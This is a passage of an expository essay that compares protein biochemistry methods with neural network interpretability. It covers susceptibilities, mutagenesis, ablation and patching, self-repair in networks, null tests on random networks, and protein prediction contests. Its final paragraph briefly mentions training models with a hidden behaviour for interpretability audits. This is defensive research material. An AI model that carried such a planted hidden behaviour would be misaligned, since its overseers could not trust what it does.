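The average over a protein's shapes has the same form, with the Boltzmann shares in place of *q*. Physics fixes those shares once a biologist has chosen the conditions. For a network, someone has to choose the shares directly, and there is no equivalent of body temperature to guide the choice. The people who use a model may send it text very different from its training data, so the training data are not necessarily the right choice, even though they shaped the weights.

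The choice of text can even change whether a neuron appears to help or hurt. Suppose a neuron raises the score of the right next token by 0.4 in computer code and lowers it by 0.1 in ordinary prose. On a collection of text that is half code, its average contribution is +0.15, so an interpreter would call it helpful. On a collection with 5% code, the average is −0.075. Both figures are correct, but the neuron helps on average only in the first collection.

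Descriptions of neurons can fail in the same way. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. A neuron could seem to respond to one idea in one collection of text and a different idea in another. Someone who had used only one collection would have had a clear description and no reason to doubt it.

Rare states are also easier to miss in a network than in a protein. An NMR tube with half a millilitre of cyclophilin A, at the concentration Eisenmesser and colleagues used, holds about 2 × 10¹⁷ molecules. If 3% of them have a certain shape at any moment, the tube contains about 6 × 10¹⁵ molecules in that shape, even if no one suspects that it exists. But an interpreter who tries 10,000 random prompts on a network has about a 90% chance of never seeing a behaviour that one prompt in 100,000 triggers.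 If the behaviour requires a kind of text that is missing from the collection the prompts are drawn from, a larger sample won't reveal it either.

An interpreter should therefore state which inputs a claim about function is based on, and report results for different kinds of text separately instead of averaging them. Deliberately searching for unusual inputs also makes sense, as Tigges and colleagues did when their AI agents wrote text to activate particular neurons.

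### Measuring the response to a change in the data

Since a part's function depends on the data, one can try to learn about the part by changing the data slightly and measuring how the part responds. Researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, have developed this idea using a quantity called the susceptibility. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field.

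Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, start with the ordinary training data and mix in a small fraction *h* of something else, such as legal text. They then ask how much this would change some measurable property φ of one part of the network:

χ = (1/*n*β) × ∂⟨φ⟩/∂*h*, at *h* = 0

The brackets in ⟨φ⟩ mean an average over many slightly altered copies of the network. A copy with weights *w* and average loss *L*(*w*) counts in proportion to exp(−*n*β*L*(*w*)), where *n* is the number of data points and β is a constant, so copies that predict badly hardly count. This is the Boltzmann formula with loss in place of energy and *n*β in place of 1/*RT*. A further term keeps the copies close to the trained weights. The "states" here are nearby settings of the weights, not patterns of activations.

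For φ, Baker and colleagues vary the weights inside one attention head, hold all other weights fixed, and record how much the loss rises.

Calculating χ doesn't require any retraining, because the derivative equals a covariance that one can estimate with the original data mix:

χ = −(⟨φ Δ*L*⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨Δ*L*⟩)

Δ*L* is a copy's loss on the added data minus its loss on the ordinary data. For a single token in its context, the loss on that token replaces the loss on the added data. Suppose three equally weighted copies have φ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and Δ*L* values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The average product is about 0.227 and the product of the averages is 0.22, so χ is about −0.007.

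In this example, the changes to the head that do the most damage overall also do the most damage to the prediction of this token, so the head probably helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". A positive value means that the head makes the token harder to predict, which they call "suppression". They interpret the signs after subtracting each head's average over all tokens.

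They applied the method to a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. They calculated the susceptibility of every head to many thousands of tokens, then looked for the principal components of the results.

| Component | Share of the variation in layer 0 | Share in layer 1 | Main pattern in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Where words begin and end |
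| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Pairs of tokens that repeat earlier ones |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, less clearly |

The second component separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in four models trained from different random starts. This is a success, since nothing in the calculation identified those heads in advance. But earlier work had already found the circuit, and the component accounts for less than 2% of the variation. A researcher who didn't know what to look for might well have ignored it.

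In the same study, the function of some heads depended on context. One head had a positive susceptibility for the token "to" in ordinary English and a negative one when "to" was part of a command in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another head treated the slash in web addresses and the slash in "either/or" constructions in opposite ways. Averaging over all uses of each token would have hidden these differences.

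For two heads and two kinds of text, Baker and colleagues compared each token's susceptibility with the change in its loss when they ablated the head, and found almost no correlation. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities provide information that ablation doesn't. It could also mean that one of the two measures is a poor guide to what a head does on a particular token, and we can't tell which one from this comparison.

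### From known circuits to new ones

*Embryology of a Language Model* applied the method to the same small transformer throughout its training. It treated a token's susceptibilities across all sixteen heads much as biologists treat the activity of many genes in a cell when they use guilt by association. On a map of the tokens, a group of spaces stuck out from the rest, which the researchers called the spacing fin. Spaces further out along the fin followed longer runs of spaces, so the model seems to have learned to count them.

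Nobody had described the fin before, so finding it is more interesting than finding the induction circuit again. The fin is a clue to a function, but the researchers don't know how the counting works, and a few particular heads don't seem to be responsible for it. The fin's size may also be due to the tokenizer, which often gives spaces their own tokens.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and automatically grouped those with similar susceptibilities into 510 clusters. The clusters follow a token's role more than its identity. For example, asterisks used for multiplication and for formatting fell into different clusters, while different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign fell into the same one.

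About half of the clusters, 259, matched a feature from sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M, so this may understate the agreement. Autoencoders use activations, while the clusters are based on the effects of changing weights, so a match between them is better evidence than agreement between two autoencoders. A match could still reflect patterns in the text that any method would pick up, and it gives little information about which parts of the network handle those patterns. The clusters also stayed coherent when the researchers recalculated the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Searching those larger models from scratch produced fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, possibly because the sampling gets harder.

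The best evidence that susceptibilities capture something real comes from using them to change a model. *Patterning* (2026) raised or lowered the weight of training examples according to the second component, which is associated with induction, and this made the induction circuit form earlier or later. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) used them to predict the conditions under which particular inputs are most informative to a network learning from a physical system, and confirmed the prediction by experiment.

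These tests matter because the formula describes an idealised response. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out, it averages over weights close to the current ones, which is different from continuing to train the network. Real training follows one path and may move far from where it started.

Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 to analyse every attention head in one saved copy of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, so cost is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. They are less sure that simple statistics will be enough to interpret the results in large models, and by January 2026 nobody had demonstrated the method on a frontier model.

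## Testing an inferred function by changing the parts

A protein's or network's structure, even with all its states known, gives only a hypothesis about what a part does. A researcher can test the hypothesis by changing the part and checking whether the protein or network changes as predicted. The result can still mislead, because changing a part often does more than remove one function and other parts may make up for the loss.

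### Changing one residue

In site-directed mutagenesis, biologists alter a gene so that cells build the protein with a different residue at one chosen position. The gene usually sits on a small ring of DNA. Biologists order short strands of DNA that match the gene except at the letters they want to change, and use these to copy the whole ring, so the copies carry the mutation. Bacteria then make the altered protein from the copies.

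An activity assay measures how fast the enzyme works. The biologists mix it with different concentrations [S] of its target, time the appearance of the product, and fit the results to

rate per enzyme molecule = *k*cat [S] / (*K*M + [S])

*k*cat is the enzyme's top speed, and *K*M is the concentration of its target, [S], at which it reaches half that speed. When the target is scarce, the rate is roughly (*k*cat/*K*M) × [S], so *k*cat/*K*M measures efficiency.

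A mutation can improve one of these numbers and worsen the other. In *Targeted mutagenesis of a thermophilic mevalonate kinase for efficient catalysis*, replacing one isoleucine with serine raised *k*cat from 0.096 to 0.485 per second but also raised *K*M from 0.02 to 0.21 millimolar. The mutant is about five times faster when the substrate is plentiful, but the original enzyme is faster below about 0.027 millimolar. Which enzyme looks faster in a single measurement therefore depends on the substrate concentration used.

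### A thousand mutants of one enzyme

In *Revealing enzyme functional architecture via high-throughput microfluidic enzyme kinetics*, Markin, Mokhtari and colleagues (2021) tested nearly every position in PafA, a bacterial enzyme of 526 residues that removes phosphate groups from other molecules. They replaced each residue once with glycine, which has almost no side chain, and once with valine, which has a medium-sized, water-repelling one. A chip with 1,568 tiny chambers let them make and purify the mutants in about ten hours. They measured 1,036 mutants in more than 670,000 reactions, and 702 of the mutants differed detectably from the normal enzyme in some aspect of catalysis.

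The team tested the obvious explanation, that many of the mutants had partly unfolded, by adding urea, which unfolds proteins. If some of a mutant's molecules were already unfolded, 3 molar urea should have cut its activity more than a billionfold. Activity fell only about sixfold in all the mutants, as expected if urea merely inhibits the enzyme.

But many mutants had misfolded and stayed stuck in an inactive shape. The team showed this by producing the same mutants at 23 °C and at 37 °C, then testing them under identical conditions. One mutant, with glycine in place of tyrosine 103, worked normally when produced at 23 °C but was 260 times less active when produced at 37 °C. Someone who had tested only the 37 °C batch might have concluded that tyrosine 103 takes part in the reaction.

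Markin and colleagues compared the enzyme's reactions with two target molecules to separate misfolding from damage to the chemistry. One molecule reacts so easily that binding is the slow step, which hides mild damage to the chemistry. For the other, the chemistry is the slow step. Misfolding leaves fewer working enzymes, so it slows both reactions by the same factor. The team calculated from the two rates that mutations harmed catalysis at 161 positions and folding at 232, though the paper's abstract gives 232 as a number of mutations.

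Many of the positions that affected catalysis were far from the active site. Two active-site residues, Lys162 and Arg164, hold one oxygen atom of the target. Removing both slows the normal reaction about 100,000-fold but has no effect on the reaction with a related kind of target, in which that oxygen is bonded to another group. A mutation elsewhere that slows only the normal reaction therefore probably disturbs this contact. The team found such effects at 156 of the 494 positions they could measure. Of the 23 residues with effects above tenfold, 15 lay beyond the layer of residues that touch Lys162 or Arg164, and four of those 15 were on the enzyme's surface.

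The most striking was Asp473, a surface residue 20 Å away. Replacing it with valine weakened the contact more than 60-fold, while replacing it with glycine had less than a twofold effect. Nothing in the crystal structure suggests that Asp473 is important. Since glycine removes the side chain with little effect, valine probably weakens the contact by distorting the protein chain nearby. So the experiment shows that a change at this position can disturb the active site, but not that Asp473 normally helps with the reaction.

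Comparing PafA with its relatives wouldn't have revealed most of this either. A mutation's effect on activity correlated only modestly with how conserved its position was in an alignment of 14,505 similar sequences.

The mutants also hint at PafA's selected function. Phosphate is a product of the reaction, and an enzyme that binds its product tightly is slower to begin the next reaction. Of the mutations, 331 made PafA bind phosphate more tightly and only 73 made it bind less tightly. Random changes rarely strengthen a protein's binding, so Markin and colleagues suggest that evolution selected residues at many positions to keep phosphate binding weak.

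### Changing two residues at once

Changing residues one at a time doesn't show whether two of them work together. For this, biologists use the double-mutant cycle, which compares the normal protein, each single mutant and the mutant with both changes. Pagano, Toto and colleagues (2021), in *Double Mutant Cycles as a Tool to Address Folding, Binding, and Allostery*, define the coupling between residues X and Y as

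ΔΔΔ*G* = ΔΔ*G*(both) − ΔΔ*G*(X) − ΔΔ*G*(Y)

Each ΔΔ*G* is the change in free energy that a mutation causes, for example in the free energy of binding a target. Suppose that changing X weakens binding tenfold, a ΔΔ*G* of 1.4 kilocalories per mole at room temperature, and that changing Y does the same. If the residues act independently, changing both weakens binding a hundredfold, the ΔΔ*G* is 2.8, and the coupling is 0. If changing both weakens binding only tenfold, the coupling is 1.4 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.4. Once X has been changed, changing Y has no further effect, as one would expect if each residue affects binding only through its contact with the other. Some papers, such as *Double and triple thermodynamic mutant cycles*, define the coupling with the opposite sign.

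The subtraction also removes the effects of some unintended damage. If changing X shifts the surrounding chain, the same shift usually occurs in the double mutant, so its effect cancels out. This works best with small changes, such as shortening a side chain, because a large change may disrupt the single and double mutants differently. Mutations that greatly weaken binding are also a problem, because a measurement that is accurate for the normal protein may be unreliable when binding is a hundred times weaker.

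Researchers have used the method on barnase, a bacterial enzyme, and barstar, the protein that blocks it. Pairs of residues less than 7 Å apart tended to be coupled, while the effects of changing more distant pairs were additive. But distance didn't fully predict coupling. Lys27 and Asp39 were strongly coupled and Arg59 and Glu76 fairly weakly, though both pairs are contacts between oppositely charged residues. In some other proteins, residues that don't touch were coupled. The pattern of coupling in one domain changed when researchers tested it with its neighbouring domains attached.

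### Removing a part of a network

Interpretability researchers usually test a part of a network by ablation. They replace the part's activation with another value while the network runs, then measure how the output changes. They have to choose a replacement value because the next layer always receives some number.

In activation patching, the replacement activation comes from a matched prompt. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of "The manager", which should be followed by "is", and "The managers", which should be followed by "are". An interpreter runs the plural prompt and saves one component's activation, then runs the singular prompt and replaces that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now leans towards "are", the component carries information about grammatical number.

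| Replacement value | What it assumes | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero is the part's neutral value | Unrelated predictions collapse too |
| Average over many texts | The network could produce the average | The average is far from every real activation |
| Value from a random prompt | That prompt brings in nothing relevant | The result changes from prompt to prompt |
| Value from a matched prompt | The prompts differ only in the property under study | The result fails for other matched pairs |

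Zero is a natural replacement value for the output of a unit in a sparse autoencoder, because the unit is usually off. Zero is a poor choice for a part that always outputs about the same large number, because later layers depend on that number.

Replacing activations with their averages can fail too. If two neurons together store a position on a circle, as in the modular addition network, their average is the centre of the circle. The intact network never produces that value, so later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

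An activation taken from another prompt is realistic, but it carries information from that prompt, so researchers usually average over many prompts. Matched prompts control this better, but patching between them can't test the effect of information they share. A component that represents only that the subject is a person would have the same activation for "manager" and "managers", so patching it would change nothing, even if the model uses it.

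Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these choices on one scale. They studied how models judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements with opposite answers. If a neuron's activation is *a* on one statement and *a*′ on its partner, with midpoint *m*, then replacing it with a value *v* amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes its information about the answer, and a dose of −1 sets it to the value it has for the opposite statement.

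Suppose a hypothetical neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so *m* is 4. Setting the activation to zero gives λ = 2(4 − 0)/(2 − 6) = −2, which pushes the model further towards "false" than a real false statement would. If the neuron's average over ordinary text is 5, mean ablation gives λ = 0.5 and leaves half the signal. Replacing the activation with a value of 6 from another true statement gives λ = 1 and changes nothing. Three interpreters could therefore get very different results for the same neuron by choosing different replacements.

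### When two parts back each other up

The double-mutant formula also works for networks, with a rise in loss in place of a change in free energy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing part A raises the loss by 0.02, removing part B raises it by 0.01, and removing both raises it by 0.50. Then

coupling = 0.50 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.47

Either A or B can do nearly the whole job when the other is missing, so ablating just one barely reduces performance. An interpreter who ablated parts one at a time and kept only those whose removal reduced performance by more than 0.05 would discard both and miss the mechanism.

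Restoring parts can reveal effects that removing them misses. With both parts gone, restoring A leaves only the 0.01 increase in loss from lacking B, so the loss falls by 0.49. Restoring B instead lowers it by 0.48. Mueller recommends such two-way tests, in which researchers also switch a part on where it is normally off. But the test has to start with both parts off, which is easy with a matched prompt that silences both and much harder without one. Testing every pair is rarely practical. The roughly 10,000 pieces that VPD found in a small language model form about 50 million pairs, and there could also be groups of three or more.

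The formula has a weakness in networks that it mostly lacks in proteins. When two mutations act independently, free energies should add up, but nothing guarantees this for losses or probabilities. The bracket circuit described earlier shows the problem. Bushnaq and colleagues removed two MLP pieces, separately and together, and the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.158, 0.243 and 0.046. The coupling depends on how one measures the damage:

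| Measure of damage | Removing each piece | Sum | Removing both | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability | 0.389 and 0.304 | 0.693 | 0.501 | −0.19 |
| Rise in loss | 1.24 and 0.81 | 2.05 | 2.48 | +0.42 |
| Fall in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | 1.86 and 1.32 | 3.19 | 3.22 | +0.03 |

The two pieces seem to overlap when measured by probability, seem to back each other up when measured by loss, and look independent when measured by log-odds. Log-odds are probably the best choice here because a network adds up contributions to each token's score before converting the scores into probabilities. The gap in the invented example is large enough to show up on any of the three measures.

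Single ablations can also miss parts that act early in a chain. Previous work traced how the model Pythia-70M continues a numbered list with "4", and found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number but has no visible inputs. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that feature instead of on the final prediction, and found earlier features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

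### Evidence that networks compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer, and by how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

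For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would cause, even though ablation may also disrupt later layers. In one example, when the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. This happened even though the model had trained without dropout, which switches off random parts during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

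*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this to single attention heads in several models and to a broad sample of ordinary text. Compensation in later layers was common but incomplete and noisy, and it varied a lot between heads.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the parts that compensate are active all along, rather than idle until something fails. In each of four models, they found one or two "core" neurons that carried 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. Even in the untouched model, many later parts worked against the core, and they did so more strongly when the core's output was stronger. Weakening the core reduced this opposition, which looked like repair.

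To test this, they varied the dose in steps. A true backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level and then switch on. A brake should ease off steadily, so that the part's contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = constant + γλ

A negative γ means the part opposes the core, and a positive γ means it passes on the core's signal. The line, fitted at three doses, predicted the contribution at two others with a median error of 9% of each part's range. Of the 81 parts tested, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of these opposed it.

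This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these parts. But the researchers chose the parts because their output weights promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The relationship also stopped being linear once the core's value went beyond what the pair of statements would naturally produce.

Three of the four models had two core neurons, which allowed something close to a double-mutant cycle. Changing both neurons affected the later parts more than changing either one alone. For small doses, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. When only one was changed, the other still carried part of the signal, so the redundancy was partial, unlike the near-perfect redundancy in the invented example. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown near-perfect redundancy in a large language model,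 and that when parts have similar effects, those effects usually add up, which would make each part detectable by itself.

### Editing a network by hand

A stronger test of an inferred function is to use it to build something new. Protein engineers do this when they redesign an enzyme to act on a different target. Bushnaq and colleagues tried the equivalent on their small language model, aiming to make it complete every emoticon as ":o", a surprised face.

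They couldn't simply make "o" more likely after every colon, since most colons have nothing to do with emoticons. But their decomposition had found six pieces in the MLP of layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They picked one, left its reading direction *v* alone and replaced its writing direction *u* with

*u*′ = −α*o*

where *o* is the direction, scaled to length 1, that raises the score of the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because *v*·*x*, the number that multiplies the writing direction, is negative when this piece responds. With α = 3 and *v*·*x* = −2 (an invented value), the edited piece adds 6 units in the direction of "o".

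Without any training, the edit made the model start predicting surprised faces. To measure side effects, the team compared the edited model's predictions with the original's on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon and on general text. They also trained two LoRA adapters, which are small adjustments to the same weight matrix, to produce the same change while disturbing other predictions as little as possible.

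An adapter trained on only 10 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit near emoticons, but larger ones on text in general. With 947 examples, the adapter had smaller side effects on both. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the hand edit's side effects as similarly low to those of fine-tuning, but acknowledges a performance gap. The full paper calls the investigation very preliminary and the example cherry-picked, because the model seemed to have a few pieces used only for emoticons. Some of the side effects may arise in layer 3, which also reads the edited piece's output.

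The edit gives evidence about when the piece is active. If the piece had also responded to colons in recipes or timetables, the model would have started putting "o" there as well. The edit gives much less evidence about what the piece originally contributed, because the researchers overwrote that contribution.

### Cost, precision and damage

Experiments on networks take far less time and equipment than experiments on proteins. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop tool to drastically speed up the study of enzymes* reports that the chip used for PafA can do years of work in a few weeks. Even so, testing every pair of positions in PafA, with only one replacement at each position, would take 138,075 double mutants and about 90 chips. A researcher can run a small network thousands of times in minutes, and needs no new equipment to test a different part.

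Network edits are also more precise than mutations. They leave the network's other weights unchanged, and an interpreter can undo them exactly. A mutation replaces one group of atoms with another, so it adds atoms as well as removing them, which is why valine and glycine had such different effects at Asp473. The mutation is also present from the start of folding, so the rest of the protein can fold differently around it.

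Precise edits can still do unintended damage. An ablation may push activations into ranges that never occurred in training, and later layers may then behave in ways that reveal nothing about what they normally do. This resembles a mutation that unfolds a protein, but it is harder to notice because the network still returns a set of probabilities. Markin and colleagues could detect misfolded PafA because it appeared as an extra band when they separated the proteins on a gel, and an enzyme that cuts misfolded chains destroyed the misfolded protein.

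Interpreters can check whether the replacement value lies within the part's normal range, and whether a smaller change to the part has a proportionally smaller effect. They can also measure an ablation's effect on an unrelated behaviour as well as the one they are studying, much as the PafA study used a second target molecule. General damage should harm both behaviours. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that one layer 3 piece in the bracket circuit mainly keeps activations at their usual size. If so, removing it should also harm the prediction of "her" after "The princess lost", which has nothing to do with brackets.

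## Checking an explanation against chance, rivals and known answers

An interpreter may find a part of a network that responds to favourable film reviews, remove it, and see the output change as predicted. But the same method might have given an equally convincing result for a network that had learned nothing, and a different explanation might fit the evidence just as well. Biologists test their methods on problems whose answers other people already know, which interpreters can rarely do.

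### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many places that some were bound to match by chance, and it did not correct for this.

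*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence that interpretability methods produce similar false findings. An untrained network has random weights and has learned nothing, so any account of what it has learned must be wrong. Yet most of the main methods have produced plausible accounts of such networks. Maps of the pixels that an image classifier relies on can still look sensible after its weights are randomised. Sparse autoencoders find features that look interpretable in random transformers. Circuit searches and intervention-based methods have also produced explanations of random networks.

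In the paper's example, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights and looked for directions in its activations that correlated with whether the review was favourable. Several passed the usual 5% threshold, as expected by chance. Testing 50 directions in each of 12 layers would produce about 30 passes out of 600 even if none of the directions were related to the reviews. One standard correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests.

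Those corrections don't solve the problem with probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. On the random BERT, a probe still did better than guessing, and this wasn't luck. A random network turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different activations, and the probe can learn from labelled examples which goes with a good review. The researcher may then credit the network with something the probe learned.

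The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and count how many score as well as the trained one. If *b* out of *B* copies do, then

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *B*)

If three of 100 copies match the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get *p* below 0.05 if none of them matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random copies for each. On the film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

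The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160M. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomised only the layers after them. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. It did somewhat better with trained layers than with random ones, and the gap was statistically clear by the final layers. Much of the location information was therefore already in the embeddings.

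This probe can't provide evidence that BERT has a representation of favourable reviews, though BERT may still have one. The right kind of random copy depends on the claim. Randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference, while randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything.

Biologists are less likely to make this mistake, because a random chain of amino acids usually doesn't fold into a definite shape that they could over-interpret. A random network, however, always produces activations that differ between inputs. Interpreters of neural networks therefore need the comparison with random copies more than biologists do, and can make it more easily. But it is only a minimum test, as the paper acknowledges, and a method can pass it and still give the wrong account of how a trained network works.

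### Counting the explanations that fit

For decades, two accounts of how lysozyme works fitted its crystal structure. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that far more rival accounts can fit a neural network. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every possibility.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both are". Another is "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the second is 1 and the first isn't". An interpreter would want to know which of these the network uses, and which neurons carry out each step.

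Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by testing whether each possible piece of the network could still compute XOR with everything else deleted. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way of reading its neurons as logical steps that agreed with the neurons' activations. They found 536 readings per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total.

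They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. To test a match, they used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. Suppose some neurons are thought to compute whether at least one input is 1. With inputs 0 and 0, the answer is no, and the network outputs 0. With inputs 1 and 0, the answer is yes. If the researchers copy those neurons' activations from the second run into the first, the network should behave as if at least one input were 1, and its output should change to 1. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

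| Width of the hidden layers | Median readings of circuits | Median placements of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 38 | 8 |
| 5 neurons | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The numbers of readings and placements grew quickly with the size of the network, even though the researchers left out networks for which they had found no explanation. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had only one placement. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the numbers, up to about four tasks. This suggests that a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity for alternative explanations.

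It is unclear how much of this applies to large models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers were only three neurons wide and had to separate just two digits. Each layer of a language model has to do far more, which might rule out some rival explanations, although the model also has far more layers and neurons in which rivals could fit.

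### Whether the rivals matter

One reply is that it doesn't matter if several explanations fit, as long as they make correct predictions or let people control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Méloux and colleagues mention this example as a reason to doubt that a unique explanation is always achievable.

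But the two formulations agree about every experiment, while rival circuits often disagree once someone edits the network. The two ways of computing |*x*| described earlier give the same outputs until someone removes a neuron. So the reply works only if the interpreter states which predictions they need. Either account of |*x*| is enough to predict a model's ordinary outputs. But when an interpreter wants to remove a dangerous ability without damaging anything else, choosing the wrong account could make the edit fail.

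Another reply is that the counts are large because the criteria are lax. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Like the two backup parts described earlier, either neuron can do the job alone, so the circuits "A", "B" and "A and B" all look perfect. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves both "A" and "B", which are equally small.

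Changing one neuron at a time does help. If the input is 1 and the interpreter forces A to 0, B keeps the output at 1. The explanation that uses only A predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 0 instead rules out the explanation that uses only B, which leaves the explanation that uses both.

Many of the 85 XOR circuits may be rivals only in a weak sense, because each had to work only when everything outside it was removed. The worst-case ablations that Bushnaq and colleagues used would probably rule out many of them. But interchange interventions are also stricter than deletion, and 159 placements passed those. Stricter tests clearly reduce the number of possible explanations, but nobody has shown that they usually leave only one.

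When several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, or at least describing what they have in common. This seems right. Biochemists could be confident about which bond lysozyme cuts long before they knew what Asp52 does, because both proposed mechanisms involved cutting the same bond. Similarly, an interpreter might be able to say which layer of a network handles a task without knowing which of several algorithms the layer uses.

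### Blind tests of structure and function

Biologists can also test a method on cases where someone else has the answer. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) does this every two years for protein structure. Laboratories that have solved a structure but not yet published it give the organisers the protein's sequence. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. Teams cannot adjust their methods to fit the answers because they have not seen them, and the results show everyone which kinds of problem remain hard.

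The main score for a single protein runs from 0 to 100. Assessors superimpose the prediction on the experimental structure and calculate the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their experimental positions. The score is the average of the four percentages.

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2024 round, CASP16, in which 110 groups submitted over 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. The median best score for single proteins has been above 90 since AlphaFold 2 entered in 2020. It hardly rose in 2024, probably because most predictions already agree with experiments as closely as the experiments' own errors allow. Some predictions suggested corrections to the experimental structures. The proteins whose best prediction scored below 90 were usually large.

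Other problems are further from solved. For complexes of several proteins, the score for predicting which residues touch across the boundary averaged about 0.8 out of 1, and antibodies bound to their targets were especially difficult. Predictions of RNA structure were poor unless a similar structure was already known, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Predictions of a protein's alternative shapes were also generally poor without a known example to copy. According to CASP's timetable, the next round released its targets between April and July 2026 and will hold its conference in December.

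The equivalent contest for function is the Critical Assessment of Function Annotation (CAFA). Teams predict Gene Ontology labels for many proteins, and the organisers wait for experiments to add new labels to the databases. They then score the predictions for the proteins that gained labels. They rely on new labels because nobody ever knows a protein's complete function.

*Advances in protein function prediction from the fifth CAFA challenge* reports that the best methods beat every method from earlier rounds. It attributes the improvement to protein language models, predicted structures and more experimental labels. A sixth round opened in October 2025 with $50,000 in prizes (Friedberg 2025, *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation*).

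A related benchmark called LAFA runs continuously. Its score combines precision, the share of predicted labels that are right, with recall, the share of the right labels that the method predicts:

*F* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 7,401 proteins from September 2025 to March 2026, the leading method, PROTEA, scored 0.391 out of 1 on a measure that gives more weight to more specific labels. A version that only searched for similar proteins scored 0.324, so similarity still accounts for most of PROTEA's score. PROTEA did much better on proteins with no experimental labels (0.477) than on proteins that already had some labels of the same kind and gained more (0.215).

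Scores for function are harder to interpret than scores for structure. A solved structure gives a position for nearly every residue, but records of function are less complete, so a predicted function that looks wrong may be correct but unrecorded, like some of the copied labels.

### What a contest for networks could use

Neural network interpretability has nothing as well established as these contests. A contest could use networks whose algorithm the organisers already know, such as the transformers that Sun and Toneva built by hand. The answer would then be exact, but hand-built networks may be much tidier than trained ones, and methods that do well on them may fail on trained networks.

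Organisers could also train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask entrants to find it, as in the audits that Shone and Dunlap used. These models are more realistic, but the organisers wouldn't know which parts of the model produce the behaviour, so they could score claims about behaviour but not about mechanism.

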